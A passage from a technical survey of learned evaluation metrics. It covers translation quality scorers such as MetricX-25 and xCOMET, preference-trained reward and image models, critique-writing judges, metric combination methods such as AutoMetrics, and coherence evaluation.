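Ordinary translations can also serve as unrated training data. *T5SCORE* (Qin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) trained a multilingual model to generate one text in a pair of translations or paraphrases from the other, then used the probability it assigned to a text as a quality score. On WMT's 2020 data, the best version trained without ratings reached a tau of 33.3 on the same scale. Further training on human judgements raised it to 36.0, slightly above COMET's 35.4. For summaries, though, the versions trained on translation ratings did worse than those trained without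 ratings; ratings are most useful when they come from the same task.

### MetricX-25

MetricX-25, Google's entry in the 2025 WMT contest, applies the same method to a much larger model, Gemma 3 12B. Gemma generates text, so it processes each token using only the tokens before it. MetricX-25 uses Gemma's parameters to initialise an encoder, which can use the whole input at every position, then averages the token vectors and adds a regression layer.

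Each input names the source and target languages, and adds the country if a language has several major varieties. This should help the evaluator recognise when text that looks untranslated is acceptable, as it may be when translating between two dialects. The input then lists the source text, the reference if there is one, the translation and a label for the type of score wanted.

The developers first trained the model on z-normalised DA scores, reversing the signs so that lower meant better and clipping the scores to between −1 and 1. They then trained it on equal amounts of MQM and raw DA data, converting the DA scores to an MQM scale from 0 to 25. For example, a DA score of 80 becomes 25 × (1 − 80/100) = 5.

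They labelled the MQM examples "MQM" and the DA examples "ESA". They used DA scores in place of ESA scores because the two have the same scale and a similar spread, and they kept the only year of ESA ratings for validation. The label lets one regression layer produce two different scores for the same translation, depending on which kind of rater the developer wants to imitate.

Mixing in DA data largely fixes a problem that appeared in the previous version. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) found that training on MQM in the second stage made the evaluator worse on languages with no MQM data. For English to Czech, its agreement with DA raters fell from 59.5% to 57.4% on single translations and from 87.6% to 82.9% on systems. Adding some DA examples back reversed most of the loss on these languages.

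Juraska and colleagues tested the parts of MetricX-25's recipe on WMT's 2024 data. "Single" is the percentage of pairs of translations of the same text that the evaluator ranks the same way people do, including ties. "Systems" is a similar measure for whole translation systems, but it also accounts for how certain it is from the ratings that one system is better.

| Training | English–German, single | ESA languages, single | English–German, systems | English–Spanish, systems | ESA languages, systems |
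|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA only | 50.4 | 54.7 | 85.6 | 82.1 | 87.7 |
| MQM only | 54.7 | 54.2 | 85.6 | 78.6 | 86.5 |
| DA and MQM mixed | 54.7 | 54.9 | 85.2 | 78.9 | 87.8 |
| DA, then MQM | 55.4 | 55.0 | 85.9 | 78.1 | 85.7 |
| DA, then a mixture | 55.7 | 55.1 | 86.6 | 77.9 | 87.1 |

The full recipe, in the last row, is best on single translations, though for English to German it scores only about a point higher than training on MQM ratings alone. At the system level, no version is clearly best, and for English to Spanish the full recipe scores more than four points below training on DA alone. The developers trained each version only once, so differences of a few tenths may be due to chance.

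MetricX-25's results are similarly mixed when compared with MetricX-24's. On single translations, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 55.5% for English to German and from 53.9% to 57.7% for Japanese to Chinese. On whole systems, it rose from 89.7% to 92.0% for Japanese to Chinese but fell from 87.4% to 85.8% for English to German and from 79.9% to 77.0% for English to Spanish. These figures somewhat favour MetricX-25, because its developers used the same 2024 data to choose which saved version to keep.

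Training on more ratings did not always produce a better evaluator. MetricX-25's developers left out the 2021 DA scores for translations into English because of their low quality. MetricX-24's developers left out the 2020 MQM ratings after finding that their models consistently did better without them.

### Synthetic bad translations

The translations rated at WMT come from real systems, which rarely return an empty string or a fluent but unrelated sentence. An evaluator trained only on those ratings has little basis for scoring such outputs. MetricX-24's developers made artificial examples and assigned MQM scores to them by rule, and MetricX-25 reuses this data. The table shows how the rules would apply to the reference "The board postponed its meeting until Friday." The last two columns give the percentage of test pairs that MetricX-24 ordered correctly, for instance by scoring a damaged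 translation worse than the original.

| Kind of output | Made-up example | Assigned score | Without synthetic data | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | (nothing) | 25 | 51 | 94 |
| Random words | city the continuous two also train filter | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Fluent but unrelated | The museum opens at nine on weekdays. | 25 | 81 | 99 |
| Part missing | The board postponed its | 5 to 25 | 69 | 96 |
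| Repeated | The same sentence twice | 25 | 88 | 94 |
| No final punctuation | The board postponed its meeting until Friday | 1 | 84 | 85 |
| Identical to the reference | The board postponed its meeting until Friday. | 0 | 76 | 80 |

Without synthetic data, the evaluator was hardly better than chance at scoring an empty output below a real translation. A very small amount of synthetic data corrected this. The second stage of training used only one synthetic example of each kind for every 5,000 ordinary examples. The developers dropped the repeated sentences from the final training set because the evaluator detected them anyway.

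The punctuation examples hardly helped, and Juraska and colleagues suspect that the labels are the reason. A reference with its full stop removed gets a score of 1, which is nearly perfect, even if the reference was a poor translation. The last row also assumes that the reference is good, though a system's translation may be better.

Agreement with people on ordinary translations barely changed, from 61.2% to 61.8% for English to German and from 54.6% to 54.4% for Chinese to English. A developer who looked only at those figures would have missed the problem with empty outputs. The improvement may be narrow, since the test examples were made by the same procedures as the training examples. MetricX-23, whose synthetic data covered only empty outputs and exact copies of the reference, ordered every empty example correctly but only 38% of the repeated ones.

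### Predicting where the errors are

A single score does not show an editor what to fix. MQM and ESA ratings also include marked errors in the text, so developers can train an evaluator to predict these too. In xCOMET, a tagger that marks errors and a regression layer that predicts the score share one encoder.

Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, trained the tagger to label each token of a translation as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. The loss combines both tasks:

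L = (1 − λ)(y − ŷ)² + λ × tagging loss

The tagging loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the annotator's label, and λ sets how much this task counts. Training has three phases:

| Phase | Human ratings | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 million DA ratings, 36 language pairs | 0 |
| 2 | MQM annotations from a collection covering 14 language pairs | 0.983 |
| 3 | About 25,000 translations, each with MQM annotations from three people | 0.055 |

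The second phase focuses on tagging, and the third shifts the emphasis back to the overall score. Severe errors are rare in MQM data, so Guerreiro and colleagues added synthetic ones, such as phrases repeated up to ten times and random sentences in place of translations.

To score a translation, xCOMET joins neighbouring error tokens into spans and adds up their penalties, using MQM's weights for minor and major errors and 10 for each critical one. It subtracts the total from 25, with a minimum of zero, and divides by 25. "The board postponed it's meeting untill Monday," which had an MQM score of 7, would get (25 − 7)/25 = 0.72 if xCOMET marked the same errors. The final score is a weighted average of this number, which has a weight of 2/9, and three regression scores from running the model with the source, the reference, and both.

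On WMT's 2022 news data, the larger xCOMET model's scores for single translations had an average correlation of 0.609 with human scores. A score computed from its error marks alone reached 0.525, slightly above COMET-22's 0.507, so the marks contain much of the useful information. The mark-based score had a correlation of 0.82 with the regression score that used both source and reference, so the marks don't fully explain that score, and the two can disagree about a particular translation.

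Guerreiro and colleagues also introduced errors into translations in which xCOMET had found none. For Chinese to English, the larger model failed to mark any error in 0.2% of translations with a negation error, 2.9% of those with a changed number and 6.9% of those with a changed name. It missed 17% of cases in which a language model had replaced some words, although a few of those replacements may have been harmless. Earlier COMET models were weak at detecting errors in numbers and names. Guerreiro and colleagues think the more varied bad translations in xCOMET's training data may explain the improvement.

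GemSpanEval, which Google entered alongside MetricX-25, writes out the errors it finds instead of tagging tokens. It is a version of Gemma 3 27B trained on MQM annotations to list the wording, severity and category of each error. Unlike a tag, the wording alone may not show where an error is, because a comma or "the" may occur several times in the translation. In WMT's 2024 English-to-German data, 21% of error spans were not unique. The model therefore adds enough neighbouring words to identify the right occurrence. Most such spans are short, so this raised its accuracy score by only 0.08 points out of 100. The model also sometimes repeated itself until the output was unreadable, which a tagger cannot do, and the developers had to substitute an earlier model's answers when preparing their contest entry.

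On the 2024 data, xCOMET and GemSpanEval scored nearly the same, averaging 20.5 and 20.3 out of 100 for how well their marks overlapped with people's. For Japanese to Chinese, Gemma scored higher with only a prompt (28.4) than after training on human annotations (25.3). Even a version whose training data included the test annotations for that language pair reached only 37.1. Juraska and colleagues point out that annotators' habits vary widely between years and languages, which makes the marks hard to predict from the text alone.

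### Labels from a stronger judge

Developers can avoid some of this inconsistency by training on another model's labels. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) built a translation model for the company Cohere that would also find errors and estimate quality. In early experiments, training on human labels alone was only marginally better than their baseline and left the model far behind the best available models. They suspected that the human annotation was inconsistent. They then had a strong judge model mark and score errors in real machine translations, and trained on those labels instead.

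This is consistent with MetricX-25's gains from human ratings. A new regression layer starts with random weights and cannot produce a useful score until it has learned from labels. A large language model can often find and rate errors without this training, so fine-tuning it on inconsistent ratings may help little or even make it worse, as with Gemma on Japanese to Chinese. But Cohere's report gives no figures for the experiment and does not say how the human labels were used, so it is weak evidence about how much human ratings can contribute.

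Judge models are more consistent than human annotators. *Hy-MT3* describes a test in which ten annotators each scored 651 translations and a prompted judge scored each translation ten times. The standard deviation of the scores for a translation averaged 15.6 points among the annotators and 3.3 among the judge's runs. Some of that gap is inevitable because the annotators were ten people with different opinions, while the judge's scores all came from one model. The judge was also reasonably accurate, agreeing with expert-revised scores on 59.9% of pairs, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator, though three of the ten annotators agreed more often than the judge did.

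A judge can also make consistent mistakes, which a model trained on its labels will tend to copy. More labels from the same judge will not average these mistakes out. When Cohere's team used a judge's scores to train a translation model, quality fell in a few languages with little training data, which the team attributed to the judge being weak in those languages. Synthetic labels may therefore be least reliable in the languages where developers most need them, because human ratings are scarce for many of these languages too.

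## Training on preferences, written verdicts or few ratings

Regression needs numerical scores, usually thousands of them. A developer may instead have a log of which of two images users picked, a strong language model that can explain what is wrong with a text, or a few dozen thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each requires a different way of building the evaluator.

### Learning from choices

When people pick the better of two outputs, they leave no number for a model to predict. The evaluator still has to produce a number, so developers need a rule that turns two scores into the probability of a choice. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, give its standard form. For an input x, a chosen output y₁ and a rejected output y₂, it is

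P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the evaluator's score and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) turns any difference d into a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

L = −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Suppose the evaluator gives the chosen output 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of that choice is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) = 69%, and the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If people had chosen the other output, the predicted probability of their choice would have been 31% and the loss 1.17.

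The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference is σ(d) − 1, or −0.31 in this example, so training pushes the two scores further apart. When the model already assigns a 99% probability to the rater's choice, the gradient is only −0.01. The choices to which the model assigns a low probability therefore affect training most, and some of them will be raters' mistakes. The rest of the design can stay the same as for regression.

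### Why the scores have no zero point

Only the difference between two scores enters the loss. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same 69% probability as 1.2 and 0.4, so training doesn't favor either pair. Because both outputs in a pair answer the same input, the evaluator could add a different constant for every input without changing its loss. An answer that scores 1.2 may therefore be the better of two bad answers, and it isn't necessarily better than an answer to another question that scores 0.9.

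Picking the best of several answers to one question is safe, because any constant is the same for all of them. So is comparing two generators by their average scores on the same inputs. A rule such as "publish everything above 1.0" is not safe unless the developer also collects some absolute ratings and checks what a score of 1.0 corresponds to. Developers often overlook this. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) notes that many image evaluators are trained on pairs but then used to score single images.

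Training on choices is the better option when the choices already exist, such as when users pick an image to download, or when the evaluator will choose among outputs for the same input. An evaluator trained this way is poorly suited to accepting or rejecting single outputs.

### Reward models for text

Chatbot developers use this method to train reward models. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, from 2024, is based on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1. Its loss also accounts for how strongly raters preferred the chosen answer, which the basic formula ignores. GRM, a reward model with only 3 billion parameters, learned from a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. Its developers constrained the model's internal vectors to help it handle unfamiliar text.

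In November 2024, the best text reward models picked the preferred answer in about 94% of pairs on RewardBench, a common test set, according to *METAMETRICS* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025).

### Image preference models

Several image evaluators are trained on datasets of human preferences. ImageReward was trained on annotators' comparisons of images that text-to-image models had made from the same prompt. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices by ordinary users, who typed their own prompts on a website and marked which image they preferred or declared a tie (*Towards General Preference Alignment*, 2026). In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained the third version of the Human Preference Score (HPS) and tested it against the others, and *HPSv3++* (2026) extends it.

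The table shows how often each model picked the image that people preferred, on test pairs from four datasets. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Starting model | Human choices in its dataset | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | CLIP | None | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
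| PickScore | CLIP | 584,000 | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.17 million | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| HPSv3++ | HPSv3, moved to Qwen3-VL-8B | 212,000 more | 66.0 | 70.5 | Not reported | 86.7 |

PickScore scores nine points higher than ImageReward at predicting the preferences of Pick-a-Pic's users, but more than three points lower at predicting those of ImageReward's annotators. This is probably partly because each model learned the taste of a different group. The two groups also judged different images and followed different instructions. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that ImageReward's annotators rated how well each image matched its prompt, among other things, so ImageReward's scores put more weight on prompt match than PickScore's do.

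HPSv3's main advantage is that it starts from Qwen2-VL, a language model that also takes images as input, rather than from CLIP or BLIP, which are fairly small models that relate images to text. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP under the same conditions, it reached 63.5% on HPDv3's test pairs, while Qwen2-VL-7B with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss reached 76.3%.

HPSv3 also changes the loss to allow for unreliable labels. It predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each image's score, then averages the choice probability over both images' distributions. If the means are 1.2 and 0.4 and both standard deviations are 1, the predicted preference for the first image is about 64%, compared with 69% from the means alone. The change raised accuracy by 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic, but by less than a point on each of the other three test sets.

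To train HPSv3, Ma and colleagues had between 9 and 19 people judge most pairs and used only those with more than 95% agreement, apart from choices made by users of the image generator Midjourney. This removes a lot of noise but also most of the pairs on which people are split, so HPSv3 may be overconfident about close calls.

The new preference data for HPSv3++ consists entirely of comparisons between images that one recent generator made from the same prompt, with looks and faithfulness to the prompt judged separately. These comparisons are closer to how developers use a reward model than comparisons between a strong generator and a weak one. However, the ten-point gain of HPSv3++ on HPDv3 is hard to attribute to this data. After training on it, the model scored 76.5%, no better than HPSv3. Its score rose to 86.7% in a second stage, which mostly added unlabelled images and trained the model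 to spread its scores for them further apart. On the two older test sets in the table, HPSv3++ is slightly worse than HPSv3.

### What preference training can damage

A chosen image often looks better and also matches its prompt better, so a model can predict many choices from looks alone. Su and colleagues tested for this by giving evaluators one image and two captions, only one of them correct. HPSv3 scored the correct caption higher 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they take to be the general model it was trained from. Ma and colleagues, who trained HPSv3, say they started from the older Qwen2-VL-7B, so part of the gap may be a difference between the two Qwen models. However, Su and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen model on ImageReward's data, and it too lost much of its ability to tell what an image shows.

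Updating fewer of the model's parameters hardly helped. Training the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether an image fits its prompt, instead of a new scoring layer, preserved most of the ability but lowered preference accuracy by two points. The best remedy was to add pairs that match one image with two prompts, such as "a cup to the left of a plate" and "a cup to the right of a plate". Since the image is the same in both cases, its looks can't help the model choose. The pairs came from existing tests of visual reasoning, so no new ratings were needed, and the resulting model improved on both kinds of test. These pairs also compare scores across prompts, so a prompt-specific constant no longer cancels out of the loss.

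### Writing a critique before the verdict

Some developers fine-tune a language model to write a critique and then a verdict. The Prometheus models are a well-known example. Prometheus 2, from 2024, can either score one output against written criteria or choose the better of two.

The critiques in the training data usually come from another language model. Kartáč and colleagues note that Prometheus, TIGERScore, InstructScore and Themis are built on openly available models, but that their developers used proprietary models such as GPT-4 to write, filter or label training examples. Themis also learned from human annotations.

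Kartáč and colleagues built OpeNLGauge without proprietary models or human ratings:

1. They collected outputs from more than a hundred systems that summarise, answer questions, hold conversations, write stories or describe data.
2. Five open models each looked for errors in an output, judging one quality at a time, such as coherence or conciseness. For each error they quoted the words, explained the problem and gave a severity from 1 to 5. They then chose an overall grade from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent".
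3. A sixth model merged the five lists of errors, and software averaged the five grades.
4. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on the results, about 38,000 examples, which took six hours on one graphics processor.

Training made the small model much better at judging whether news summaries are factually consistent with their articles. Its correlation with human ratings, averaged over two sets of summaries, rose from 0.25 to 0.64, matching a prompted GPT-4. The five large models together reached 0.68 and Themis 0.67. Human annotations therefore gave Themis no clear advantage on this task, although Themis did better overall across the tasks that Kartáč and colleagues tested.

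### Do the written reasons help?

Writing down errors first might improve a model's grades, because the model has to examine the text before grading it. These results can't confirm that, because Kartáč and colleagues trained the small model on critiques and grades together and did not train a second copy on grades alone. In the closest thing to a test, they removed a set of rules from the large models' prompt, including one that required at least one error to justify any grade below the top. Agreement with people fell on average, by up to 5.6 points, but removing the other rules may have caused the drop.

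There is better evidence on whether the reasons are right. Five experts checked critiques of 40 basketball reports from each of three systems:

| System | Marked text really contained an error | Explanation correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpeNLGauge, five large models | 83% | 63% |
| OpeNLGauge, small trained model | 72% | 39% |
| TIGERScore | 32% | 38% |

The small model usually identifies a real problem, but only two in five of its explanations were fully correct, and another one in five were partly correct. It had not seen basketball reports before, so it may do better on familiar material. A judge's scores can be useful even when many of its explanations are wrong, and a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the accompanying score is right. For now, the case for written reasons is that they help people find errors and check the judge's work, since no gain in agreement has yet been demonstrated.

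A model trained specially for evaluation does not always outperform a newer general model. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave automatically written scoring guides to a Prometheus judge and to the general model Qwen3-32B. Qwen agreed better with people on 14 of 20 sets of ratings.

A fine-tuned critic is most useful when someone will act on the critique, when the criteria change from one job to the next, or when a company can't send its texts to an outside provider. It is slower than a model that outputs one number because it generates a paragraph for every text it scores.

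### Combining evaluators that already exist

Training a model of any size on 50 or 100 ratings is difficult. Ryan and colleagues tried it with ModernBERT, a successor to BERT, and the Kendall correlation between its predictions and human ratings was less than 0.1 on four of five tasks. Learning how to weight a few existing evaluators takes far less data, because there are only a few numbers to fit.

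MetaMetrics combines metrics from the research literature to predict human ratings. Winata and colleagues convert every metric's scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and fit the combination in one of two ways. The first searches for weights by trying a set, measuring the Kendall correlation with human ratings, and using the results so far to choose the next set. The second uses XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees and can learn that one metric matters only when another is low.

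For tasks without a standard split, MetaMetrics fitted its combination of metrics on 30% of the ratings and tested it on the rest. On SummEval's news summaries, the best single metric was a GPT-4 judge, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.422, and the best combination reached 0.447. Without any metrics that use large language models, the best combination reached only 0.210. The quality of the component metrics mattered much more than the fitting. In translation, the fitting added nothing, since MetaMetrics scored 0.825 on WMT's overall measure for 2023 and a simple weighted average of the same metrics scored 0.827.

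### AutoMetrics

A new product may have no suitable metrics to combine. AutoMetrics therefore writes some of its own:

1. **Generate.** A language model compares outputs that people rated high and low and proposes what separates them. By default it produces 17 prompted judges. Ten each score a single criterion, five have a detailed guide to each score, one sees rated examples, and one has a prompt that software has tuned on the ratings.
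2. **Retrieve.** A search over written descriptions narrows these judges and a library of 48 stored metrics to the 30 most relevant candidates.
3. **Regress.** The software weights the candidates by how well they predict the ratings, keeps the top five and fits the weights again. It then drops any generated judge with a negative weight.
4. **Report.** The developer gets the list of criteria with their weights.

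Thirty candidates and 50 ratings would give ordinary regression wildly unstable weights, especially when the candidates overlap. Ryan and colleagues use partial least squares instead. After z-normalising each metric's scores, it looks for the weights w, with a total length of 1, that maximise

cov(Xw, y)²

where X holds the metrics' scores and y the human ratings. The solution makes each weight proportional to that metric's own correlation with the ratings. If three metrics have correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0, their weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. An output that is one standard deviation above average on the first metric and half of one below on the second gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, which a last step converts to the units of the ratings.

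Considering metrics one at a time keeps the weights stable, but it counts near-duplicate metrics twice. For travel plans, for example, the two highest-weighted criteria were "Cultural and Local Integration" and "Cultural and Local Experiences".

Ryan and colleagues tested AutoMetrics on five tasks. The table gives Kendall correlations with human ratings. The prompted judge and AutoMetrics both used Qwen3-32B.

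| What people rated | Fine-tuned ModernBERT | MetaMetrics | Best stored metric | Prompted judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.246 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.039 | 0.204 | 0.327 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.054 | −0.214 | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code suggestions | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.223 | −0.119 | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

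AutoMetrics came first on all five datasets, though often narrowly. Ryan and colleagues report a largest gain over a prompted judge of 33.4%, on product descriptions, but the correlations in the table imply 40%. Both figures are uncertain because that dataset has only 100 items and the judge's result varied a lot between runs, with a 95% interval of ±0.13. Another prompted method, which chooses and weights three criteria for each request without using ratings, reached a correlation of 0.353 on travel plans. When GPT-4o-mini replaced Qwen, AutoMetrics failed on travel plans, with a correlation of −0.034 compared with 0.199 for the plain judge.

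MetaMetrics' negative correlations occur on the two smallest datasets, which have 57 and 37 training examples. Ryan and colleagues tested only the XGBoost version, which is flexible enough to fit noise in so few ratings. Also, none of the metrics MetaMetrics combines was designed for product descriptions or travel plans.

Most of the 48 stored metrics were unnecessary. Across 25 runs, AutoMetrics made 125 selections, and 103 of them were judges it had generated. Twenty of the other 22 were reward models, which were most useful for rating chatbot helpfulness, the task they were trained for. With fewer than 80 ratings, the software now leaves out the stored metrics by default, because some of them will match the ratings in a small sample by chance.

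When a language model was used to make outputs worse, their AutoMetrics scores fell in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the task. Ryan and colleagues also used the scores to improve the instructions of an airline customer-service agent. The agent's success rate on 25 test tasks rose from 60% to 72%. It was 68% when they used the true success signal instead, but the difference between 72% and 68% is well within the margin of error.

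Changing the underlying language model makes the fitted metrics less accurate, so a team should keep its ratings and rerun the whole procedure when it upgrades its judge.

Ryan and colleagues varied the number of ratings from 5 to 160 on one task and from 5 to 640 on two others. Agreement with people levelled off at about 80 ratings on all three. The method therefore suits a team with little data, but further ratings improve it little because it fits only five weights. The correlation for code suggestions levelled off near 0.15, too low to trust the score of any single suggestion. A team that can collect thousands of ratings or choices will probably get more out of them by training a model.

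## Judging the coherence of longer text

A text is coherent when its parts fit together, so that each sentence builds on earlier ones and the reader can follow how. Here is a made-up news item in two versions:

- The board planned a vote for Tuesday. A storm delayed two members, so the board lacked a quorum. The chair therefore moved the vote to Friday.
- The chair therefore moved the vote to Friday. The board planned a vote for Tuesday. A storm delayed two members, so the board lacked a quorum.

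Both versions contain the same grammatical sentences and the same facts, but the second opens with "therefore" before giving any reason, and the reader has to put the events back in order.

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had experts score news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence and, separately, on three other qualities. The table gives average scores for the human-written references and two of the systems.

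| Quality | What raters judge | References | Fast-abs-rl | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How well the sentences build on each other | 3.26 | 2.38 | 3.63 |
| Fluency | The quality of each sentence on its own | 4.79 | 4.50 | 3.97 |
| Consistency | Whether the article supports every statement | 4.47 | 4.67 | 3.40 |
| Relevance | Whether the summary selects the important content | 3.77 | 3.52 | 3.30 |

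Fast-abs-rl picks sentences from the article and rewrites them. The resulting sentences are good but often don't connect. GPT-2, used without training on summaries, produced more coherent text but made more claims that the article did not support. The reference summaries scored poorly on coherence partly because the dataset's makers built many of them by joining separate bullet points.

Coherence is hard to rate. Three experts scored each of the 1,600 summaries, then rechecked scores that differed by more than two points, when they could see the other experts' scores. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71, though some of the increase may have come from experts deferring to each other, and they still disagreed most about coherence and relevance. Five crowd workers also rated each summary. Their average scores had almost no correlation with the experts', and they tended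 to give a summary similar scores for all four qualities. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), which studied summaries in several languages, found agreement of about zero when annotators rated the same four qualities, and kept only coherence and consistency.

Coherence also means different things in different tasks. For dialogue, Kartáč and colleagues define it as how meaningfully a reply continues the conversation, and for stories they include logical consistency. A story that contradicts itself is therefore incoherent, but a summary can still be coherent if it contradicts the article it summarizes.

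### Training on damaged text

Few datasets contain human ratings of coherence, so developers usually make incoherent examples by damaging good texts. An evaluator trained only on these examples has not learned from human ratings, so its scores need to be checked against them.

The entity grid, which Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata introduced in 2005, represents a text by the things it mentions. For each sentence, software records whether a noun is the subject (S), the object (O), in some other role (X) or absent (–). This is part of the grid for the first version of the news item:

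| Sentence | board | vote | storm | chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | O | – | – |
| 2 | S | – | S | – |
| 3 | – | O | – | S |

Each column shows how a noun's role changes from sentence to sentence. "Board" is a subject in the first two sentences and absent from the third. Coherent texts tend to stay with the same few things for a while, so a model can learn which changes are typical of coherent text. But the grid leaves out almost everything else, including the misplaced "therefore" in the second version of the news item. That version also mentions the vote in two neighbouring sentences, so by this measure it has at least as much continuity as the first version.

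Developers train such a model by pairing original articles with copies whose sentences have been shuffled, and rewarding the model for scoring the original higher. The same task, called the shuffle test, became the standard way to compare coherence models. It needs no human ratings, and one article can supply many pairs. Later models replaced the grid's counts with neural networks that also process the words.

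Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, damaged texts in a different way. Their evaluator, UniEval, is a version of the language model T5 that answers a yes-or-no question about each quality, such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" The score is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

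For coherence, the "Yes" examples were reference summaries. To make the "No" examples, software replaced one sentence in a reference summary with a sentence from a similar summary. In the news item, "The board approved a new logo in March" might replace the sentence about the storm. The resulting faults are closer to those of real summaries than the faults made by shuffling sentences, but the method assumes that the references are coherent, and SummEval's ratings show that they often aren't.

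Before this stage, UniEval learned related tasks, including deciding whether a sentence was the opening of a given article. When Zhong and colleagues left that task out, UniEval's correlation with experts' coherence ratings fell from 0.546 to 0.498. *A Novel Computational and Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment* (2023) similarly reports that training first on tasks related to coherence improved coherence scoring, while training on translation or on labelling names and parts of speech barely helped.

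### From shuffled articles to generated text

In *Rethinking Coherence Modeling*, Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2020) tested whether success on shuffled text carries over to machine-written text. They trained five models on shuffled *Wall Street Journal* articles, then checked how often each model scored a human translation of a news document above a machine translation of it, using 20,680 pairs from WMT. People who compared a sample of these translations usually judged the human one more coherent. The last column of the table gives agreement with people's rankings of summaries, where 1 is perfect.

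| Model | Shuffled articles | Human over machine translation | The same, after retraining on translations | Agreement on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity grid | 81.6% | 51.8% | 48.7% | 0.52 |
| Neural entity grid | 84.4% | 54.8% | 52.6% | 0.70 |
| Neural grid with word vectors | 88.5% | 49.3% | 56.8% | 0.57 |
| Transferable model | 91.8% | 48.7% | 57.7% | 0.38 |
| Unified model | 93.2% | 43.4% | 77.4% | 0.35 |

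The two best models on shuffled articles were the two worst on both translations and summaries. Mohiuddin and colleagues point out that two translations of a document present its sentences in the same order. Learning to detect misplaced sentences therefore doesn't help a model compare them.

Retraining on pairs of human and machine translations raised the unified model's accuracy by 34 points, but the model could have learned to recognise human translations by their vocabulary or style rather than to judge coherence. Its agreement with people's rankings of the machine translations rose only from 0.78 to 0.83. This agreement is also hard to interpret, because all five models scored between 0.76 and 0.80 before retraining, even though their accuracy on the translation pairs was near or below chance.

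Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, trained the language model RoBERTa on the shuffle test and reached 97.8% accuracy after about ten minutes of training. They suspect it learned signs of shuffling rather than coherence, and propose using the test only on models never trained on shuffled text. GPT-2, for example, can compute the probability of the original and shuffled versions, and the less probable one counts as shuffled. A medium-sized GPT-2 got 91.2% of the *Wall Street Journal* articles right this way.

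They also made the test harder by shuffling blocks of consecutive sentences. In a 20-sentence article, shuffling single sentences separates most of the 19 pairs of adjacent sentences, but shuffling four blocks of five separates at most three. As the blocks grew from one sentence to five, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 53.8% on Reddit stories and from 98.7% to 94.5% on legal texts.

Laban and colleagues compare GPT-2's average of 78% on the largest blocks with about 95% for people. But the people judged only newspaper articles, and GPT-2 scored 85% on those. On newspaper articles, people still did better, but by about nine points instead of seventeen.

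### Summaries, stories and long documents

Evaluators now predict coherence ratings of short news summaries moderately well. On SummEval, Kartáč and colleagues report that the rank correlation with expert ratings was 0.575 for UniEval, 0.582 for G-Eval with GPT-4 as the judge, and 0.604 for the average of their five open models. UniEval came close to GPT-4 even though it is much smaller and used no human ratings, but its training was designed for summaries. Of the five open models, Command R+ had the highest correlation for consistency (0.633) and the lowest for coherence (0.239), so a model that checks facts well may still be poor at judging structure.

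*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two newer judges with SummEval's experts, using Krippendorff's alpha. For coherence, agreement with the experts was 0.50 for Gemma 3 and 0.59 for Qwen 3.5, both still below the agreement among the experts. For fluency, both judges had negative agreement with the experts. The instructions may partly explain this, because they called for text without formatting problems and SummEval's summaries are entirely in lower case.

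Results for stories are harder to interpret. On HANNA, a set of 1,056 rated stories, ROUGE-1 correlated with human coherence ratings at 0.567, compared with 0.528 for Kartáč and colleagues' five models. ROUGE-1 only counts words shared with a reference story, so it cannot measure how the parts of a story fit together. Rank correlations were lower and nearly equal, at 0.389 for ROUGE-1 and 0.393 for the five models. A few stories with extreme scores probably account for much of ROUGE-1's 0.567.

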